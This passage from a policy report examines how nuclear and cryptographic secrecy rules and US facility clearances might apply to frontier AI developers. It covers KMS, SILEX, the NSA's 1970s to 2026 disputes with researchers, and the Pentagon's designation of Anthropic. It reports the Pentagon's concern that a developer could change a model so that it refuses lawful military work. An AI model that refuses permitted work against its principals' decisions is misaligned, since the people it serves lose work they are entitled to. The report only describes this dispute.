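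KMS responded by volunteering to work under the AEC's security rules. In February 1970 its representatives met the commissioners and proposed a research programme that several commercial organisations would pay for and the AEC would keep secret. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI developer that accepts government security around a model no one has commissioned. The AEC had to consider whether the reactor idea could be separated from possible weapons. It also asked who owned the patent rights, since Brueckner had been a consultant to several AEC laboratories and had sat on its fusion advisory committee. An AI developer could face the same question if its staff had tested models for the government and seen classified results.

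The AEC agreed to the research in 1971, and KMS built a laser laboratory. The AEC decided what KMS could say, but it was also a competitor, because its weapons laboratory at Livermore was working on the same approach with public money. In 1972 the AEC allowed Livermore's physicists to publish the basic idea of compressing fuel with lasers, which ended the secrecy around the part of Brueckner's work that investors most needed to understand. Many details of pellet design stayed secret much longer.

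On 1 May 1974 KMS beat Livermore to evidence of fusion when it detected neutrons from a pellet that its laser had compressed. But it was still far from producing useful energy, and private money was running out. Siegel asked Congress for support, collapsed while testifying in March 1975, and died soon afterwards. KMS survived on federal contracts, largely by making fuel pellets for government laboratories, until it lost that work in the early 1990s.

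Secrecy held at KMS, and the company became an ordinary contractor. Secrecy is hard to blame for this, since nobody else had a commercial fusion reactor either. It may have made private finance harder to find, because investors could not easily get independent scientists to check the work. It also did little to protect the company from competition, since its main rival already had clearances.

At least one fusion researcher outside the system reported a worse experience. In a letter published in Physics Today under the title *Fusion classification*, the researcher, who received no government funding and had never had access to secrets, alleged that US officials had tried to suppress his papers. He wrote that the Energy Department had worked with the British government to stop an English journal from publishing one of them, and that the AEC had sought help from a Soviet official who edited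 another journal. If this is accurate, the AEC drew a Soviet editor's attention to research that it wanted to keep from the Soviet Union. He was describing his own dispute, so his account needs some caution.

### SILEX and the licensing of secret plants

The Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, in Sydney. Its shareholders paid for the early work. From 1996 the company also received money from USEC, a US enrichment corporation that the federal government owned until 1998, so the project was mostly but not purely private. FAS reports that in 2001 the US Energy Department decided that the process contained privately generated Restricted Data.

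American officials could not simply order Silex, in Sydney, to keep its laser enrichment technology secret, but a 1999 agreement between the United States and Australia allowed both governments to protect it. Silex had its own reasons to cooperate, because the United States was the most promising place to build a plant, and nobody could build one there without a federal licence. Arms-control groups, including FAS, objected that laser enrichment would make it easier for countries to hide a weapons programme. Classifying the process did not address their concern, which was about building it at all.

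Silex could still sell rights to the secret process. It licensed the technology to General Electric in 2006. General Electric's joint venture received a federal licence in 2012 for a plant in North Carolina, but never built it because demand for enriched uranium had weakened after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Silex and the Canadian uranium company Cameco later took over the venture, which applied in 2025 for a licence to build in Paducah, Kentucky. A privately owned secret can therefore pass between companies for more than twenty years, provided each buyer meets the security rules.

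The government has classified private information under the Atomic Energy Act in cases other than SILEX, which Secrecy News first described as the only one before issuing a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who headed the Energy Department's classification office, remembered at least one other case, involving a similar laser process. His predecessor Bryan Siebert recalled that some of the KMS technology had also been classified this way. Both men were relying on memory, which suggests that outsiders have no reliable list of such decisions.

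#### Clearance without a government customer

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over civilian regulation from the AEC in 1975, has a permanent system for companies like this. 10 CFR Part 25 covers clearances for the staff of companies that the NRC regulates, and 10 CFR Part 95 covers clearances for their sites and the protection of classified documents. Such a company needs these clearances because its commercial plant uses classified technology, even if it has no government contract.

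The company pays for its plant, its security and the background investigations of its staff. The NRC decides whether to clear the site, while the Energy Department decides which nuclear information is secret and writes the guides that plant staff follow. The company can sell enriched uranium to power companies, whose staff don't need clearances to buy it, but it cannot show them how the centrifuges work. If the company breaks the rules, it can lose access to the classified technology it needs to run the plant.

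Urenco's plant in New Mexico has operated under this system since 2010. Its ultimate owners are British, Dutch and German, so foreign ownership does not always rule out clearance, although the governments involved had to negotiate treaties first. Urenco's customers buy enriched uranium without getting access to the secret process that produces it, much as an AI company's customers can buy a model's answers without getting access to its weights.

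Under the Defense Department's rules, a company cannot get a facility clearance without a contract that requires access to secrets, which is a problem for the example developer. Parts 25 and 95 solve this problem, and an AI regulator could copy the arrangement fairly directly. But it would first need a new statute covering model weights, and probably a licence that developers could not operate without. The example developer currently needs no licence or approval to train its next model.

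### Cryptography before the AI companies

Cryptography was almost entirely a government subject until the 1970s, when banks and computer companies began to need it. IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977. While working on it, IBM's researchers discovered a powerful general way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES against the attack, discussed it with the NSA, and agreed to keep it secret so that the United States would keep its lead over other countries.

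That secret lasted about sixteen years. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990, and an IBM designer confirmed in 1994 that the company had known about it since 1974. IBM had paid for the research, and no law forced it to stay quiet. But it had little commercial reason to publish, since its own cipher was already safe from the attack.

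The NSA had less success with people who wanted to publish or sell their work. In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was a device for scrambling radio conversations, which Carl Nicolai and three other inventors had developed privately. The inventors of both devices complained to the press.

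The agency withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. That year its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, gave *Science* the first interview by any NSA director. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) reproduces much of it. Inman said that middle managers had requested the Davida order by mistake, because the material was already in print. He set up a higher-level committee to check such requests. When the committee disagreed about Nicolai's scrambler, Inman approved the order himself, saying that in uncertain cases he preferred to err on the side of national security.

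Davida and Nicolai had unusual success. The Defense Department's patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders over forty years, and no court had reviewed whether one was justified. Since 1945, inventors had filed only 29 claims for compensation with the department. The department had settled eight and refused ten, and most of the rest were still pending. It argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government chose not to buy. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the right to compensation was largely illusory. The committee also thought the system worked against private inventors in particular, because a contractor could at least sell a secret invention to the military.

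#### Inman's proposal and the voluntary review

Inman thought secrecy orders were too narrow, and told *Science* that Davida would have had no trouble if he had just published in an academic journal. He wanted the sort of power the AEC had over nuclear information, which would have let the government classify cryptographic research wherever it came from. In a speech in January 1979, he welcomed some private work on cryptography but warned that publications about it could harm national defence and foreign policy. Congress did not give him the power he wanted.

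The NSA also tried to gain influence through research money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic science, began sending the NSA all cryptography proposals for review. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA cipher, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman then called Adleman and offered NSA money for the same work. Adleman said he would refuse it because he feared the agency might later want to classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected. His colleague Ronald Rivest worried that the NSA's idea of cryptography was expanding into basic computer science.

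In February 1981 a study group that the American Council on Education had assembled at the NSA's request proposed a compromise in which authors would send papers on cryptography to the agency before publication. The NSA could suggest changes or ask them not to publish, but they could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that researchers should not accept even voluntary censorship. Some authors sent in papers over the following years, and the NSA seldom objected. The practice faded as the field grew and more of its researchers worked outside the United States or had never agreed to the arrangement.

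A dispute in 1989 shows how easily one person could defeat voluntary limits on publication. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, had written a paper on new ciphers, and the company sent it to the NSA while seeking permission to export the ciphers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish the paper, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one copy reached John Gilmore, a computer programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet. The government took no action against him.

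#### The export controls of the 1990s

By then the government was relying mainly on export rules, which treated encryption software as a weapon. American companies could publish and sell strong encryption at home, but the versions they sold abroad generally had to use keys of no more than 40 bits. A key of that length has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days.

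The controls also failed to keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. In the meantime, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book. The rules treated a printed book differently from software on a disk, so people abroad could buy the book and scan the code into a computer.

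American companies complained that they were losing foreign customers to competitors who could sell stronger products, and the *Bernstein* case was going against the government. The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000. The controls had probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary software by several years, which may be what the NSA most wanted. In 2015, many web servers still supported the weak ciphers created to comply with the controls, and researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

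### The 2026 pause on AI code-breaking research

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the US government. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public.

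The companies did not publish their methods, the names of the affected algorithms or the exact dates of the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and added safeguards meant to stop their commercial and internal models from helping with new attacks. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Like the example developer, they had produced something dangerous with private money, and they kept it secret even though no official had classified it.

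#### What the NSA reportedly asked for

The rest of the story depends heavily on anonymous sources. *The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with it, according to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which is based on private conversations, says the companies and officials had been discussing the subject since the summer. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

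In a 6 December story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said that Anthropic had been holding off since October, and both said that Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement.

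Three news organisations have reported the request, so it probably happened, although their sources may overlap. The extent of the pause is less certain. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. If the company had been observing a pause since October, the pause must have allowed it to publish some results.

The same two sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering more permanent rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA had shared the proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal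 requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. As of 7 December, no report showed that the government had adopted them.

These proposals would go much further than the voluntary review of 1981. An author who sent a paper to the NSA in the 1980s did not need a clearance to write it, and the agency learned only what the author chose to submit. Under the 2026 proposals, it would control who could do the research. Unlike Inman, it would also see findings before outside experts knew they existed.

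#### The dispute over who should decide

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role in a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He called research into code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said that encryption was something of a special case because the government had such a strong interest in it. He also said that officials were right to decide how companies did the work and who saw the results. His on-the-record remarks are consistent with the anonymous reports, but he was not describing a general rule for frontier AI.

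There are good reasons for some secrecy here. A company that finds a flaw in a widely used cipher cannot repair it alone, because software has to be changed at banks, in governments and on millions of devices. If the company publishes the method at once, attackers can use it before most of those systems have been updated. According to the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. Organisations with less money and older equipment will take longer.

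Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argued that the NSA's plan would fail. He told Reuters that foreign AI companies would continue the research Americans were forbidden to do, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The joint statement made a similar point, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. One Reuters source said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

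That comparison is suggestive, but a general gap between models does not show how soon a Chinese company would find these particular flaws. The company would also need skilled mathematicians, a lot of computing power and a reason to look in the right place. The pause might still be worthwhile if the main danger is theft, since a company can't lose results it hasn't produced. But the pause becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts, because defenders would also learn from the paused research.

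Soghoian also objects that the NSA has conflicting interests. The agency protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so a flaw in a cipher can be both a danger and an opportunity. He said that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). In this case the NSA publicly urged organisations to change their cryptography, as a defender would. But a permanent right to see discoveries first would let the agency delay a future warning while it exploited the flaw, and outsiders might never find out.

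#### A warning without an explanation

Secrecy also made the government's warning hard to follow. Officials announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries about cryptography already in use, but did not name the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) described the academic experts as largely silent. Soghoian understood that those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to information about the most important event in their field if they spoke publicly. People responsible for computer systems had to rely on rumours, and he feared they would rush changes that needed years of planning and testing.

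Outsiders still worked out a good deal, or believed they had. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptographic software library, noticed which algorithms the NSA treated as urgent in its guidance and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which is looser than the everyday one. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected.

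Nobody with official knowledge confirmed any of this. But when a government tells people which systems to replace first, it inevitably hints at where the weakness is. The US government gave a similar hint when it sued *The Progressive* over the hydrogen bomb article, because readers could infer from the lawsuit that the author had got something important right. The House Committee on Government Operations later asked why officials had abandoned their usual refusal to comment on such articles.

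#### Researchers who could lose access to their own work

The AI companies employ cryptographers from many countries. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify the work of some non-Americans and then forbid them to read it. Reuters reported that companies would have to seek exemptions or limit key research to American staff. These researchers would be in a stranger position than Davida was in 1978, because he knew what was in his own patent application and could continue to think about it with permission.

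Suppose 20 of the example developer's staff work on code-breaking, and half of them are foreign citizens, the same share as among all staff with access to its weights. A clearance requirement would remove most or all of those ten from the project, because the government normally clears only US citizens. The other ten would have to wait for their investigations. The people removed would still remember what they had discovered, and if they moved to a company abroad, the United States would have little control over how they used it.

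### Why some secrets lasted

The nuclear firms obeyed mainly because they depended on the government. An enrichment company needs a licence, a supply of uranium and a large plant that inspectors can visit, whereas a cryptographer in 1978 needed paper, a computer and perhaps a research grant. Frontier AI developers fall between the two. They need no licence, but they run data centres that are hard to hide and sell products that officials can disrupt. The Commerce Department's export-control letter of June 2026 had already forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, so the company may not have regarded the NSA's request as entirely optional.

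Officials can get a lot of secrecy by threatening legal action they never take. At a hearing in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey asked an Energy Department lawyer, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of using the Atomic Energy Act was more useful to the department than the Act itself. Fygi replied that this "may very well be true". Such a threat works best on a company with investors and contracts to protect. It did not stop the activists who spread Merkle's paper and Zimmermann's program, and it would probably not deter an AI researcher willing to accept the consequences of leaking a model.

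Independent discovery has ended secrecy even without a spy or a leak. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, secretly invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. American academics reinvented it and published it in 1976 and 1977, and GCHQ did not acknowledge its earlier work until 1997. The British lead lasted only a few years. IBM's lasted sixteen, but the field had far fewer researchers then. If AI systems do more of the research, the time between a first discovery and a second will probably get shorter.

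Whether a company accepts secrecy also depends on its commercial interests. IBM lost little by hiding an attack on ciphers, and Anthropic and OpenAI lose little revenue by withholding a flaw in someone else's standard. But export rules cost software companies sales in the 1990s, and those companies became some of the rules' strongest opponents. The example developer's model is more like their software than like a cryptographic flaw, because it was expensive to train, customers would pay for it, and it loses value each month it is kept secret.

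Secrecy about the cryptographic findings of 2026 also has a natural end point, when most organisations have replaced the weak algorithms. Publishing the attacks will then do much less harm, although anyone who has stored old encrypted messages could still use the attacks to read them. For a dangerous AI model, there might be no such point. It could become safe to release if defenders fixed everything it could attack, but a model that can find new flaws would presumably keep finding them.

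## Clearing the company

A facility clearance depends on a company's owners and managers and has little to do with its buildings. Most companies need a sponsor before they can begin the clearance process. Under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP) rule, as published on eCFR, they must also need classified information to meet a legitimate US or foreign government requirement. A uranium enrichment plant, however, can get its clearances from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without a government customer.

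### From sponsorship to decision

The sponsor's request describes the contract and the classified information the company will need to see. DCSA rejects requests if the need isn't obvious or the forms contradict each other, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site for cleared workers. A contract that requires only background checks or entry to a military base does not qualify.

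From the date DCSA accepts the request, the company has 20 calendar days to send its governing documents and forms, and 45 calendar days to send fingerprints and investigation requests for its key managers.

The documents must show that the company exists under US law, including the law of a state, a territory or a federally recognised tribe. The company must also be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. A foreign company therefore can't get a US facility clearance, although its American subsidiary can.

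The company then names its senior manager, facility security officer and insider-threat official. They must hold personnel clearances at the same level as the company's facility clearance and, except in unusual cases, be US citizens. The head of a company with a Top Secret facility clearance needs a Top Secret personnel clearance, even if that person never reads a classified document.

DCSA also looks at anyone else who could influence the classified work, such as directors and majority shareholders. It can require them to get clearances or let the board exclude them. To exclude someone, the board adopts a resolution, using wording prescribed in the rule, that the person will have no access to classified information and holds no position that would let them harm the company's classified work. A board could honestly affirm this about a passive investor, but it would be harder to affirm about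 an AI company's chief scientist, whose decisions about training affect every model the company delivers.

The company must also file a questionnaire, Standard Form 328, on its foreign shareholders, directors, debts, income and contracts. Foreign ties don't disqualify a company automatically, but DCSA must judge how much they matter. Industry members of NISPPAC complained in March 2026 that a question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that companies needed months to answer it. An AI developer could find it even harder to answer because, read literally, the question might cover the terms of service that every foreign subscriber accepts.

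DCSA then decides whether clearing the company is consistent with national security. It may grant an interim clearance while the managers' investigations continue. A full clearance has no expiry date.

### Delays and rejected packages

DCSA does not publish an average processing time. Jones, citing the agency's budget documents, reports that DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025 and had 247 cases pending, down from 482 two years earlier. Dividing the pending cases by the clearances issued that year suggests a wait of less than three months, but this could easily leave out the time companies spend correcting and resubmitting their packages.

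DCSA receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete, according to Jones's account of a December 2025 agency newsletter. Many companies send a chart of their staff when DCSA wants a chart of the companies that own them, up to the ultimate owner. Others give vague answers about foreign contracts, or list managers who don't match the ones in their governing documents.

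If a company resubmits a package with the same gaps as before, DCSA removes the package from the queue and the company has to start again, according to the law firm Wiley's *DCSA Implements Updated Facility Clearance Procedures*. The company may also struggle to find out what went wrong. Under DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023), the agency notifies the company when it rejects a sponsorship request but refers the company to the sponsor for details.

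The managers' own clearances are often the slowest part. In the third quarter of 2026, an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor employee took 243 days from start to finish and a Secret clearance took 197, according to ClearanceJobs. A company whose managers have never held clearances should expect to wait at least six months, unless DCSA grants it an interim clearance.

The government charges no fee to clear a company. GAO puts DCSA's spending on industrial security, which includes inspections, at more than $160 million in fiscal 2025. The company's costs come from meeting the rules, and sometimes from changing its ownership.

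### What foreign owners have to give up

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to direct the company's business in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. The rule sets no minimum foreign shareholding for FOCI. DCSA considers all the circumstances, including the home country's record of spying on the United States, whether a foreign government owns part of the company, and how sensitive the secrets are.

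Some foreign influence comes from debts or customers. A company may be able to fix that by repaying a loan, finding other buyers or moving the classified work into a separate unit. Foreign ownership of shares is harder to deal with, and the rule offers five main remedies for it.

| Remedy | When it may be enough | What the foreign owner loses | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | Access to classified information | Its shares and votes |
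| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | The same access, and some privacy on the board, which must include a cleared outside director | Its shares, votes and seat |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Any majority on the board | A minority of seats and a direct voice in the business |
| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Its votes, which cleared US citizens cast instead | Legal title and the profits |
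| Voting trust | The owner effectively controls the company | Its votes and its legal title, which pass to cleared US citizens | The profits |

The last three options trade the foreign owner's influence against the company's access to classified information. A special security agreement lets the foreign owner help run the business, but the company generally needs a separate finding that giving it Top Secret or certain other especially sensitive information is in the national interest. Congress has waived this requirement for some companies whose parents are in Britain and other closely allied countries. BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of Britain's largest arms maker, operates under a special security agreement.

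A proxy agreement or voting trust does not limit the classified information a company may see, because the owner keeps almost no control. The proxy holders or trustees join the board and run the company independently. They must be US residents with no previous ties to the company or its owner. The owner can keep a veto over a few large decisions, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of most of the company's assets. This arrangement would matter little to a pension fund, but a foreign technology group that had bought an AI company to direct its research would lose most of the control it had paid for.

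Every remedy except the board resolution also requires a permanent security committee of the board and a technology control plan. The committee meets with DCSA at least once a year, and the plan keeps foreign staff and visitors away from information they are not authorized to see. The company may also have to separate its email and networks from those of its foreign parent, and the two generally cannot share an address.

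DCSA occasionally clears a company that cannot or will not accept any of these measures, but only for a single, narrowly defined contract. Such a clearance cannot cover the most sensitive categories of information if a foreign government owns or controls the company.

### Foreign-ownership checks without secrets

The Defense Department wants to extend these checks to contractors that handle no classified information. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), DCSA now deals with foreign influence only when a company needs classified information for a contract. Under a rule proposed on 7 May 2026, companies with unclassified defence contracts worth more than $5 million would have to file the same questionnaire and disclose who ultimately owns them. If DCSA found a risk, the company would have to keep remedies in place throughout the contract.

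The department justifies the rule by saying that foreign adversaries have exploited the present gap to reach sensitive technology (quoted in Venable 2026). Pillsbury, another law firm, reports an estimate that the rule would affect more than 37,000 entities, a nearly 20-fold expansion. The baseline for that figure must be a much smaller group than the 12,500 existing cleared sites, since 37,000 is only about three times that number.

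Congress ordered the change in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020. The rule was still a proposal when the comment period closed on 6 July 2026, and Covington (2026) expected a final version later in the year. The rule would generally exclude purchases of ordinary commercial products, but Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026) warns that commercial contracts have no blanket exemption. An AI developer might therefore be exempt if it sells the Pentagon the same subscription it sells to banks, but probably not if it builds a special version.

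The proposed rule is a useful precedent for frontier AI because it would require an ownership check even when a company handles no classified information. Congress could require the same check of any company that trains a sufficiently capable model. The proposed rule does not go that far, since a developer could avoid the check by declining defence contracts.

### The example developer looks for a sponsor

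The hypothetical developer has no government contract, so nobody has a reason to sponsor it. An official can't sponsor it just because its model is dangerous.

An AI developer might still find a sponsor indirectly. If the National Security Agency tested the developer's model and classified the results, the agency might want to discuss them with the engineers who could fix any problems they revealed, and that would be a genuine need for access. A cleared cloud company that runs the developer's models on a secret network could also sponsor it as a subcontractor. Either way, the clearance would cover the test results or the customer's documents but not the weights.

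#### The 12 percent investor

The right remedy for the foreign state fund depends largely on whether its 12 percent of the votes can elect a director. Under ordinary majority voting, the fund cannot do so by itself. Under cumulative voting, where shareholders can cast all their votes for one candidate, slightly more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the votes guarantees one of *n* seats. The fund would fall just short on a seven-member board, where the threshold is 12.5 percent, but could elect a director on an eight-member board, where it is 11.1 percent.

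If the fund has no board seat and no way to win one, a board resolution may be enough. The board would identify the fund, describe its shares, certify that it can be kept away from classified information, and renew the certification each year. If the fund had a right to a seat, the developer would need a security control agreement and a cleared outside director. DCSA would also read the investment agreement for vetoes or special rights to information, and ask which government owns the fund. It might treat a fund from a close ally very differently from one from a country that spies heavily on American companies.

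These remedies protect classified information, but none of them would keep the fund away from the dangerous model. A director appointed by the fund could still vote on whether to release the weights. If Congress wanted to protect frontier models in this way, it would have to bar foreign owners from accessing or controlling the weights.

The developer could instead create a subsidiary for government work. Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for start-ups, notes that some companies do this and design the subsidiary around the security rules from the start. This arrangement would suit a developer that wanted to run a commercial model on secret networks, since the parent could keep its investors and most of its foreign staff. But the security rules would not cover the dangerous model, which would stay with the parent.

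#### The London office

The US clearance cannot cover the London office, because the rule requires a cleared entity to be in the United States or its territories. Britain's equivalent is the Facility Security Clearance, formerly called List X. The Ministry of Defence generally requires one when a company will hold material marked SECRET or above on its own premises in Britain. The company also needs a sponsor here, either a public body with a contract to award or a contractor that already holds a clearance. It must name a board member responsible for security and a security controller who manages it day to day.

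Under a 1961 security agreement, the US and British governments each promise to protect the other's classified information to a comparable standard, and each can confirm to the other that it has cleared a particular company. But an American clearance is not valid in Britain. US officials would still have to approve the release of any secret to the London office and send it through government channels. For a small project, the developer would probably find it easier to leave the London office out, even if some of the best people for the work were there.

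#### A possible timetable

Suppose an agency sponsors the example developer for a Secret clearance and DCSA accepts the request on 1 February 2027. The documents are due on 21 February and the managers' investigation requests on 18 March. If the managers have never held clearances and their cases take 197 days from 18 March, the cases will finish around 1 October. At the Top Secret level, they would finish in mid-November. An interim clearance could shorten the wait, but Jones reports that DCSA does not grant one to a company with unresolved foreign ownership, so the developer would have to settle the fund's position first.

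Clearance would take longer if DCSA returned the developer's package as incomplete or too vague. The developer might, for example, list a fund as the shareholder but omit the ministry that owns it, or describe its foreign contracts only as "various commercial customers". Until the company was cleared, its engineers couldn't see the government's classified findings about their own model, and competitors might release models with the same capabilities in the meantime.

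Clearance also complicates raising money. Suppose the fund later increases its stake to 20 percent and gains a board seat. The developer has to report significant foreign-ownership changes within 30 days, a limit that industry members of NISPPAC want DCSA to extend. The old board resolution is no longer enough, so the developer must negotiate a security control agreement. It can usually keep its clearance while it negotiates in good faith, provided no secrets seem to be at risk. If it refuses to negotiate, DCSA will invalidate the clearance. The developer then cannot bid for new classified contracts and can continue existing ones only if the customer agrees. Jones reports 24 invalidations in fiscal 2025 and no revocations.

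### What AI developers have disclosed

Frontier developers have disclosed little about the facility clearances they hold, partly because the NISP rule bars companies from using their clearances for advertising or promotion. Companies may still advertise jobs that require personnel clearances, so outsiders often learn more from job postings than from company announcements.

AI companies' statements about classified work also leave their clearance status unclear. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had been the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. OpenAI said that month, when it announced its own Pentagon agreement, that cleared OpenAI staff would be involved in the deployment. Neither announcement gave the level of the company's facility clearance or the terms on which DCSA had dealt with its foreign investors. A developer can also supply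 a model through a cleared cloud or software company, so a model's presence on a secret network does not by itself prove that its developer holds a clearance.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion.

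On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Five days later Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and Anthropic learned of this by email on 4 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Defence contractors also had to stop using Claude for Pentagon work.

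The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might change a model to stop it from doing lawful military work. Anthropic wanted assurances against two particular uses, and argued that the designation was arbitrary and unconstitutional. The Pentagon's worry has some technical basis, since any developer that trains and updates a model can change which tasks the model will perform, but this is also true of suppliers that accept the Pentagon's terms.

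Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". The judge also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but the judges disagreed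 about how dangerous the company was.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. It also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

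#### Leverage over a cleared company

The Anthropic litigation is about purchasing law, and the government did not need to take action on a facility clearance to exclude the company. It has similar power over companies that hold a clearance. A company can keep its clearance only while it needs access to classified information, so once its customers end their classified contracts, DCSA can terminate the clearance without accusing the company of anything.

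The government can also act against individuals. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The company said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, so the order did it little direct harm. If a senior manager lost a clearance, the company would have to replace that person in the role or risk losing its own clearance.

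Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because most of its customers are elsewhere, but the radar company, with only one customer, could not have. If a law required developers to hold a clearance to keep or study a dangerous model, Anthropic would be in the radar company's position, because losing the clearance would stop its main work and not just its government sales. Officials could then threaten to remove the clearance to win an unrelated argument about contract terms. Individual contractors can contest the loss of a clearance before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, but the NISP rule provides no similar hearing for a company, so a law of this kind would need to create one.

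## Clearing the staff

Even after a company gets its facility clearance, each employee who will see classified information needs a personnel clearance. The government gives these only to US citizens, and half of the 800 people who work with the example developer's weights are not citizens. Companies that handle export-controlled technology use a looser system, in which the employer vets its own staff and foreign staff can often stay. Some lawyers want AI developers to copy that system. There is little evidence on how much theft either system prevents.

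### From the questionnaire to the decision

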